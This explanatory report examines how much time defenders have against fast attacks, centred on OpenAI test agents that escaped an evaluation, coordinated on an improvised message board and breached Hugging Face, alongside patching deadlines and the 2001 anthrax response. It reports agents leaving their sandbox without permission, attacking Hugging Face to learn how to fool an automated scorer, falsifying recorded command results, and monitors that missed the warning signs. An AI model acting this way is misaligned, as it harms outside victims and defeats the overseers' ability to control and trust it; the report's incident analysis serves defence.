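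Hutchins mainly recommends prevention. Companies can keep stored passwords where an intruder cannot reach them, give every machine a different administrator password, and stop ordinary workstations from connecting to one another. These measures delay or prevent the breakout, so they move the point of no return later even if nobody has noticed the attack. They are also expensive and disruptive to introduce, which he says is why executives prefer to buy monitoring.

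Part of Hutchins's evidence is now out of date. To show that AI attackers were still weak, he cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In that test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended simulation of a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins calculated that each success cost about $8,000 to $42,000 and argued that a criminal could hire several people for that. According to Microsoft, the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to carry out its company network attack.

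On 1 December 2026 the institute reported much stronger results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every completed run, the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest test network unaided. The network was hardened, and its builders had not planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so Hutchins's argument from price no longer holds.

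The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and again there were no active defenders. The result therefore doesn't show whether an alert and a quick cutoff would have stopped them. It does weaken the case for relying on prevention, because hardening alone didn't keep them out. Hutchins also relies on automatic isolation, and argues that even an intruder with an unknown exploit has to do things that defenders can detect. A test with automatic isolation switched on would be much more informative about the dispute.

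### Attacks in which AI did most of the work

Intrusions run by AI are still rare outside the laboratory. Microsoft reports seeing few of them, and says that people still gave meaningful direction in most of the complex ones it observed. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an exception.

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the AI still had to wait for people at four to six points. Six approvals would add an hour if the operator took ten minutes over each, or six days if the operator answered each one the next morning. Such pauses give defenders extra time only if an alert has already gone off. They probably did little to slow the campaign as a whole, because the AI could work on one of its roughly thirty targets while it waited for an answer about another.

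JadePuffer, which the security firm Sysdig identified in early July 2026, was the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. Microsoft sees it as a sign that attackers are starting to move to full autonomy, according to a news article on its Digital Defense Report (Coker, 2026). Microsoft's summary gives no durations for JadePuffer, so it is unclear from this source whether ransomware without human pauses is faster than the 24 hours taken by the fastest group in the table.

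Microsoft has since seen other AI-run intrusions that resemble JadePuffer, in which the attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services with known flaws. The victims could have prevented these intrusions by patching the flaws, but attackers now often exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure.

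## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Both companies have published detailed timelines, so we can work out how long people had to respond.

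### Why the agents left the test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The attacking agents ran on either GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, or a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. About 95% of them ran on the research model, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

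Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents with large budgets kept looking for other ways to pass. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server, where they discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

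Both companies describe the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues disagree. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their findings, writes that the agents developed a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. However, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get its flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. A criminal who wanted data or money would probably have used the same access differently.

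### Five and a half days

The table gives the main steps in UTC. The times come from OpenAI's technical report, except those for the administrator rights and the last commands, which come from Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) and Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the previous event |
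|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face login tokens that it found in a public dataset | 57 h 35 min |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First internal data leave a Hugging Face server | 18 h 57 min |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 h 29 min |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator rights over several clusters of machines | 6 h 36 min |
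| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy Hugging Face's source code | 26 h 7 min |
| 13 July, 13:37 | Agents run their last commands | 12 h 47 min |

OpenAI and Hugging Face give different times for some events. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator rights at around midnight, more than an hour after the time Hugging Face gives. It also says the agents went from running code on one server to administrator access across several clusters "in under 13 hours". This is about twice the 6 hours and 36 minutes in the table, presumably because OpenAI counts until the agents had also taken control of machines in other clusters early on 12 July. The largest gap concerns a rented machine, belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, that the agents used as a base. Hugging Face says they were running commands there at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI says 08:30. None of these differences changes the overall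 account, but the intervals are not accurate to the minute.

The damage was fairly small. According to a summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agents issued destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only in a mode that simulates the result.

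### Fast steps, slow campaign

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. Over those 107.8 hours, the agents averaged about 163 actions an hour, or 2.7 a minute. A person could read a log at that rate. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, 44% of the total, or 5.3 a minute. On 10 July they took 1,135, fewer than one a minute. The count includes the two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The Decoder spreads all 17,600 actions over only the two and a half days they spent inside, which would nearly double the average.

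The real rate was higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, and the average doesn't show bursts of faster activity. Internal data came back three minutes after an agent uploaded the file that first made a Hugging Face server release it. Twenty-six minutes after that, the stolen credentials were on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes such attacks as operating "at machine speed". Individual steps were that fast, but the campaign took five and a half days. Unlike the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, this one had no human operators to wait for, so the delays had other causes.

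Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Hugging Face. The agents were on the internet for 133 hours, and for 57 of those they had no working Hugging Face login, although they were not looking for one the whole time. The agent that had started the message board asked for Hugging Face credentials at around 08:00 on 9 July, and another agent found some about 26 hours later.

The agents also depended on people's mistakes. Hugging Face users had let their login tokens end up in a public dataset. If the tokens had not been public, the agents' search might have lasted much longer or failed. The agents were later able to gain administrator rights over several clusters because somebody at Hugging Face had given a shared account far more power than it needed. noze thinks ordinary mistakes like this, more than the newly discovered flaws, turned a compromise into a serious incident.

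The agents sometimes had to wait for humans. On 10 July they asked for access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face. They gained access to a few and got no reply about others, and Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots. That day had the fewest recorded actions per hour.

The agents were much faster at assembling in large numbers. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the message board were working on Hugging Face. After one agent showed that it was possible to get internal files from Hugging Face's servers, the share rose to more than 90%, with hundreds switching over around midday. The agents also got in each other's way, duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, so 700 agents were much less than 700 times as fast as one.

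At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process unexpectedly ended the runs, but they did not identify it. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, so the stop was probably luck. Recorded actions fell by half from 11 to 12 July. The remaining agents still copied the source code a day later, but nobody knows what the full group would have done with another 36 hours.

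### How long Hugging Face had

The first leak came three minutes after the upload, too soon for anyone at Hugging Face to make a decision. The more important deadline was 22:43 on 11 July, when the agents got administrator rights over several clusters. After that, isolating a few servers would no longer have removed the agents.

If Hugging Face needs one hour to cut off the affected servers and revoke the stolen credentials, the order has to go out by 21:43. The decision time would have been 17 hours and 5 minutes if somebody had noticed the first leak at 04:38, or 5 hours and 36 minutes if the first sign anyone noticed was the command at 16:07. The one-hour execution time is a guess. Four hours may be more realistic for a company that has to work out what to revoke, and that would still leave more than two and a half hours after the 16:07 command.

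The agents were running commands on several servers by 17:58, nearly two hours after the first command. Many human intruders spread faster, and CrowdStrike's average breakout time is 29 minutes. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because breakout time measures how long an intruder takes to move from one machine to another, and the agents reached the extra servers by repeating their original way in.

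Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor noze's summary gives a time for the first alert. According to noze, several of the company's security systems produced signals during the attack, but the company did not rate them as serious enough or connect them. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face wrote afterwards that the intruder had spread "over a weekend". It also said it had changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. This suggests that nobody dealt with the signals until staff came back to work, although Hugging Face doesn't say so.

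The agents ran their last commands at 13:37 on Monday 13 July, and the final record, at 14:14, shows that the security team had already cut them off. Wijk and colleagues also saw transcripts in which agents found that their credentials no longer worked. If the cut-off came at about 13:37, it was 57 hours after the first leak, 39 hours after the agents gained administrator rights and 13 hours after they copied the source code.

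Hugging Face used AI to find and investigate the attack. Language models sorted its security alerts, and its own agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The company says that this let it match the adversary's speed, but that can be true only of the analysis, since the attacking agents had the whole weekend.

To analyse the attack, Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anybody can download and run it), on its own machines. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need near-frontier tools "within hours or even minutes", as Carrier Management (2026) reports. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the analysis. A similar delay could matter a great deal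 in another attack, because containment depends on knowing what to shut off. The agents had disguised their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, and revoking only those would have left the intruder with the rest.

A security team could have met a deadline more than five hours away if somebody had called it in on the Saturday afternoon, but nobody did. This is one case, though, and the agents were not trying to do damage. Extortionists with administrator rights at 22:43 on a Saturday could have started encrypting files that night. A more capable model would presumably also waste fewer steps.

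### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had far more time to act than Hugging Face. It could also have ended the attack at its source, because the agents ran on its own computers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know the agents were hacking Hugging Face, but its staff had seen signs of trouble on three occasions before the first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Time left before the first leak |
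|---|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No stop reported | about 46 days |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Decided that the test need not stop | about 14 days |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Signs of a break-in on the software server | Rebuilt the server, resumed tests on 7 July | 5 days 9 h |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the test after 5 h 34 min | 8 days too late |

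The decision of 27 June is the most telling, because an AI that made the same judgement faster would have changed nothing. A monitoring tool raised the alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using the software server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. They apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before.

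Agent traffic crashed the server late on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that somebody had broken into it with administrator rights. They took it offline and had a rebuilt one running at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the flaws the agents had used and reported the main one to the server software's maker. But they treated the problem as a faulty server. The leaders of incident response did not realise that agents were cooperating through a message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild.

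After the alert on 19 July, blocking ExploitGym completely took until some time on 20 July. If stopping it takes a full day, OpenAI's decision deadline for preventing the first leak was 04:38 on 10 July. That was more than four days after the July incident opened and nearly two weeks after the June alert.

### The alert of 19 July

The alert that led responders to stop the runs concerned agents breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems, not the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the agents had lost access almost six days earlier. In this smaller attack, the decision time was short. At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 15:59 they took control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

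OpenAI doesn't say how much of those five and a half hours went on investigating, deciding and acting. Some of the time must have gone on tracing the activity, since staff linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but it found one more version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week after the attack to find out that they were investigating the same incident. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had reported it to the police and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental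 attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them, and that OpenAI then realised what had happened.

During this delay, Hugging Face did not know who was running the agents, so it could not ask anyone to switch them off and could only defend its own systems. If OpenAI had made the connection on 17 July, it would have had two days to stop the runs before agents read its secrets. Schneier thinks the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. Identifying the attacker is also difficult in a RAND exercise on rogue AI agents.

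### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors its models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. OpenAI says that if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is plenty of time to stop a test, so if OpenAI is right, the attack could have been prevented without faster decisions.

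OpenAI's assessment warrants caution because the company was judging its own system on an incident it had already studied in detail, and patterns are easier to recognise after the fact. People who are paged must also still decide what to do, and in June those who received the alert let the test continue.

Monitoring also needs accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. In some, the agent had secretly run a different command. All the examples they saw were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which is encouraging for monitoring that relies on reading it. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That is hard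 to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless the monitors use different logs from those the investigators received.

The outside investigation can't establish whether OpenAI could have responded sooner. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the later break-in to its own systems. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for what staff knew in May and June and what the new monitoring would have caught.

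OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

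Their evidence on the attack itself is much stronger. They could trace messages on the board back to the agents that wrote them, and they estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. They also report details that neither company had an obvious reason to publicise, such as the early end of the main coordinators' runs.

### OpenAI's new deadlines

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, sets out the company's response times. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

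In November OpenAI added that a central system should stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The longest permitted delay from detection to halt is therefore about an hour. If these rules had applied on 19 July, staff paged at 12:03 would have had to pause the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

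The change in the default may matter more than the number of minutes allowed. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert leads to a pause unless somebody can show it was false. The June alert was not false, but the monitoring may not have put it in the most serious category, since it concerned scanning inside OpenAI's network and not an escape from it.

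The half hour for sending an alert also starts only when the monitoring detects something, so a monitor that detects problems late or not at all could still meet the target every time. In July most of the delay came before detection, since agents had been on the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert of 19 July arrived.

Some halts no longer require a person. In August OpenAI was still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, its systems automatically stopped a job if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. This is a good candidate for automation because there are few innocent explanations for a model in training being online without permission, and a mistaken stop wastes some computing time but can be undone. Automation is harder to justify for cutting off a company's customers, where a mistake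 would do more harm.

These measures take a lot of computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run.

A planned execution time can also be missed. On 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the kill switch did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run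 on a frontier model. The 35-second figure dates from after this failure, so it has a shorter track record than the problem it is meant to solve.

The halt also works only for whoever runs the model. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's switch in July, and it would have had no access to a switch at all if the agents had been running on a criminal group's computers. A victim in that position has to rely on its own alerts, credentials it can revoke quickly and staff who can be reached at weekends.

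## The rush to patch software flaws in 2026

Hugging Face could not switch off its attackers, but organisations can often keep intruders out by fixing the flaws they would use. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it releases a fix, called a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to test and install the patch, or take the system offline, before an attacker uses the flaw. More break-ins now start with such flaws. Coker reports that attacks on public-facing applications made up 24% of the incidents Microsoft saw in 2026, up from 15% in 2025.

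The number of disclosed software flaws has grown quickly, partly because AI finds so many. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in *Google* (Greig, 2026). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

Attackers exploit very few of the software flaws that are published. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security firm that sells this kind of data. Attackers exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate, 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) of Microsoft also found, in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, that attacks concentrate on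 a small group of flaws. If the 1.4% holds, about 1,400 of every 100,000 published flaws need a quick response, but it is hard to know which ones.

Software maintainers have not fixed flaws as fast as they are being found. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the ledger still lists as open.

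### How soon attackers use a flaw

Estimates of the time defenders have range from minus seven days to 80 days, but they measure different things. The news site Analytics Drift attributes the estimate of minus seven days to Mandiant. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) attributes the shortest positive estimate, under 24 hours, to Microsoft's 2026 report.

| Time | Kind of figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Source |
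|---|---|---|---|---|
| minus 7 days | mean | release of the patch | first attack | Mandiant |
| under 24 hours | median | discovery of the flaw | a working attack exists | Microsoft |
| 4 days | one flaw in BeyondTrust software | public disclosure | first group attacks | Google |
| 80 days | median of exploited flaws | publication | first known attack | VulnCheck |

Microsoft stops counting earliest, when somebody has a working attack, though Blake also describes the end point as "active exploitation". A working attack may go unused for weeks. Mandiant's mean is negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. A few extreme cases can distort it, as they can the average breakout time. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though defenders had three days to patch nine of the ten.

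VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This median is probably the best guide to how urgent a typical exploited flaw is. The number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication barely changed, at roughly 200 per half-year, so the fall seems to come from flaws that they first used after more than a month. In 23% of cases, attacks began on or before the day of publication, and quick patching could not have prevented the first of them.

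A patch can help attackers, because comparing it with the old version shows them what was wrong. Google's researchers think criminals may be using language models to speed up this comparison. In the BeyondTrust case, one group was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days.

Suppose a company learns of such a flaw on the day it is disclosed and needs two days to test and install the patch. If the attack comes after four days, the company has two days to decide whether to patch. If the attack comes after one day, the decision time for patching is minus one day, so the patch can't be ready in time. Taking the system off the internet might need only an hour, though, which would leave 23 hours to decide whether to do that.

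Most organisations are far slower. Paubox, an email security firm, reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before, and that the median fix took 43 days. That looks fast enough against a median of 80 days, but it presumably leaves out the flaws nobody fixed. The 43 days also cover much more than installing patches. NIST, the US standards agency, includes identifying, prioritising, acquiring and verifying them in the process.

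### The US government's deadlines

On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shortened the deadlines for civilian federal agencies to deal with software flaws. Agencies previously had 15 days for flaws in systems reachable from the internet and about two weeks for flaws on the known exploited list, according to Automox, which sells patching software. They must now deal with the worst flaws within three calendar days. CISA (2026) explains that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

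The new directive sets the deadline by asking whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether the system is publicly reachable, whether an attack can be fully automated, and whether it gives total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations, which reduce to this:

| Conditions that apply | Known attacks | No known attacks |
|---|---|---|
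| Reachable, automatable and total control | 3 days | 3 days |
| Reachable and one of the other two | 3 days | 14 days |
| Automatable and total control | 3 days | 60 days |
| Reachable only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Total control only | 14 days | next major upgrade |
| None | 14 days | next major upgrade |

CISA also lengthened many deadlines, which frees staff for the urgent cases. Paubox reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day rule and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

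Agencies that can't patch a system within three days may instead disable it or take it off the internet, Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. Such a step can also change the deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. According to the table, disconnecting a system extends the deadline from three days to 60 if the flaw is automatable, gives attackers total control and has no known attacks. An agency can therefore disconnect a system quickly, which is easy to undo, and take longer to patch it.

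Attacks on a flaw in the known exploited list begin before its three-day deadline starts. The deadline can limit the number of victims but can't prevent the first ones, so agencies must also look for signs of a break-in when such a flaw gives total control and has a three-day deadline. CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, asks them to establish the scope within 2 hours of the listing, collect evidence and then apply critical patches within 24 hours, and report within 72 hours. They collect evidence before patching because some of it exists only in a computer's memory and disappears when the machine is switched off.

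CISA's list also lags behind attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers target 61 flaws on decoy machines it had put online, but CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws. VulnCheck also found that only 45.8% of published flaws come with an assessment of automation and impact, so agencies have to judge the rest themselves.

The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls the three-day deadline "extremely aggressive" and points out that the rule assumes a patch or workaround exists. The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive. CISA had already demanded similar speed in October. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on a Tuesday that agencies had until that Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind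 many websites.

### If AI speeds up both sides

Would defenders be safe if AI made them faster by the same factor as attackers? Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model the open flaws in a system as a queue. New flaws join it, and each one leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. Defenders patch at a fixed rate, while attackers exploit more flaws the more there are. If patching can't keep up, the queue grows until attackers exploit everything defenders leave over. In the long run, then:

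exploits = new flaws − patches

In the main example, five flaws appear per unit of time and defenders patch half of them. AI then makes either both sides or only the discovery and exploitation of flaws four times faster.

| | New flaws | Patches | Exploits by subtraction | Exploits in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8.24 |
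| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13.23 |

The simulated figures are lower than the subtraction gives, so the ratios are more reliable than the levels. Exploits rise exactly fourfold when both attackers and defenders use AI, and more than sixfold when only attackers do. The paper's introduction claims a faster than proportional rise when both sides use AI, but its example doesn't support this.

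Equal acceleration leaves the queue at about 100 open flaws but cuts the average time each flaw spends there from 20 units to 5. Even defenders who keep pace have only a quarter of the time for each decision, and any step that needs a person's approval must become shorter in proportion. To hold exploits at the original 2.5, defenders would need to patch 17.5 flaws per unit of time, seven times as many as before.

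Extra patching capacity helps most when defenders can patch about as many flaws as appear. In another example with 100 new flaws per unit of time, a defender who can patch 100 suffers 6.79 exploits, and one who can patch 200 suffers 0.29. AI could also push defenders past this point by reducing the number of new flaws. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to eventually make code much harder to exploit, after a "critical window of risk". He runs Google's security products business, which sells defences for that period.

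The model greatly overestimates how many flaws are exploited, because it assumes that every flaw defenders don't patch eventually will be, whereas the real figure is nearer 1.4%. It also treats all flaws as equally urgent. Its best evidence is a set of patching records for more than 4,400 flaws from 260 open-source projects. Very long delays were common, so many flaws stayed open far longer than the average. When Yun and colleagues replayed these records with a policy that adjusted the patching effort over time, the average number of open flaws fell by more than 90% on the same budget. However, the model assumes that patches never break anything, and real patches can.

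### When the defence does the damage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines a faulty file of new rules for spotting attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That is more than a hundred times the roughly 75,000 machines infected by Slammer, the fastest worm on record.

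Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines, many of which could no longer start normally. Technicians had to go to them one by one, and it took until 25 July for 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows software to be running again. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights in the meantime.

CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once because such updates are meant to provide protection quickly. If it had sent the file to 1% of them first and then waited an hour, the fault would have hit about 85,000 machines. An hour's delay matters very little against an attack expected in four days, but it would have been too long against Slammer, which finished spreading in ten minutes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases.

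The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That explanation covers only one of the five outages and does not show how often hurried patches fail.

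### How long to test

A defender with a new patch has to weigh two risks. Testing makes it less likely that the patch will break something, but it gives attackers more time. Another day of testing is worthwhile as long as

outage cost avoided by testing > chance of a break-in that day × cost of a break-in

Suppose a company has a patch with a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and a day of testing would catch three quarters of such faults. Testing then saves $15,000 on average. When a break-in would cost $5 million, testing is worth the delay only if the chance of a break-in that day is below 0.3%. For most flaws the chance is well below this, since attackers never use the great majority of them. But if attackers are already scanning the internet for the flaw and the chance is 5% a day, waiting a day costs $250,000 on average, and the company should install the patch untested.

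Suppose the same patch could crash a system whose failure costs $100 million, such as air traffic control. Testing saves $1.5 million, so the operator should test for a day even though the attackers are just as fast. The right time to decide depends on the cost of a wrong response as well as the attacker's speed, so one deadline for every system will be too slow for some and too hasty for others. AI that tests patches faster could help more than AI that approves them faster, because it reduces both the risk of installing a faulty patch and the time systems are exposed.

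CISA's four questions cover only the attack, not the consequences of a failed patch. Agencies that expect "severe difficulty" with a particular patch can contact CISA, according to Wiley, but only within the same three days.

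## An anthrax release and the 48-hour target for treatment

Antibiotics can still protect someone who has already breathed in anthrax spores, whereas a software patch can't undo a break-in. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that, unlike COVID-19, does not spread from person to person. Exposed people usually feel well for several days or longer, and antibiotics started during that time usually prevent the disease. Once someone falls ill from inhaled spores, treatment often fails. The deadline for treatment therefore varies between people, and defenders have to get antibiotics to as many of them as possible before they fall ill.

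### The letters of 2001

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news companies and two senators. The surviving envelopes are postmarked 18 September and 9 October. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases. Eleven people had the inhaled form, and five of them died. The other eleven had a milder form that affects the skin.

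The first patient fell ill on 22 September, but nobody recognised anthrax until a Florida laboratory tested a 63-year-old photo editor. Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues (2002) report in *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* that he entered hospital on 2 October and the laboratory confirmed anthrax on 4 October. He died the next day. By then all nine people in the first group of cases had fallen ill. The delay from the first patient's illness to confirmation was about twelve days.

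Investigators considered bioterrorism as soon as they had the result, because the last US case of inhaled anthrax had been in 1976. Samples taken on 5 October showed spores on the man's keyboard and in his mailbox at work. On 8 October health officials began offering antibiotics to 1,114 people who had spent time in the building. Colleagues remembered him holding a powdery letter close to his face on 19 September, so the drugs came 19 days after that exposure. The two Florida patients had fallen ill within 12 days of it.

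In Washington, staff of Senator Tom Daschle opened a letter containing anthrax spores on 15 October, recognised the danger and started antibiotics promptly. Nasal swabs found spores in 28 of the 625 people tested, and Jernigan and colleagues report no illness among the Senate staff. The letter had passed through the city's main mail centre on 12 October, and the response there was slower. Dewan, Fry and colleagues (2002) describe the outbreak there in *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001*.

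| Group | Likely exposure | Antibiotics begin | Delay | Inhaled anthrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida media company | 19 September | 8 October | 19 days | 2 cases, 1 death |
| Senate office | 15 October | 15 October | under a day | none |
| Washington mail centre | 12 October | 21 October | 9 days | 4 cases, 2 deaths |

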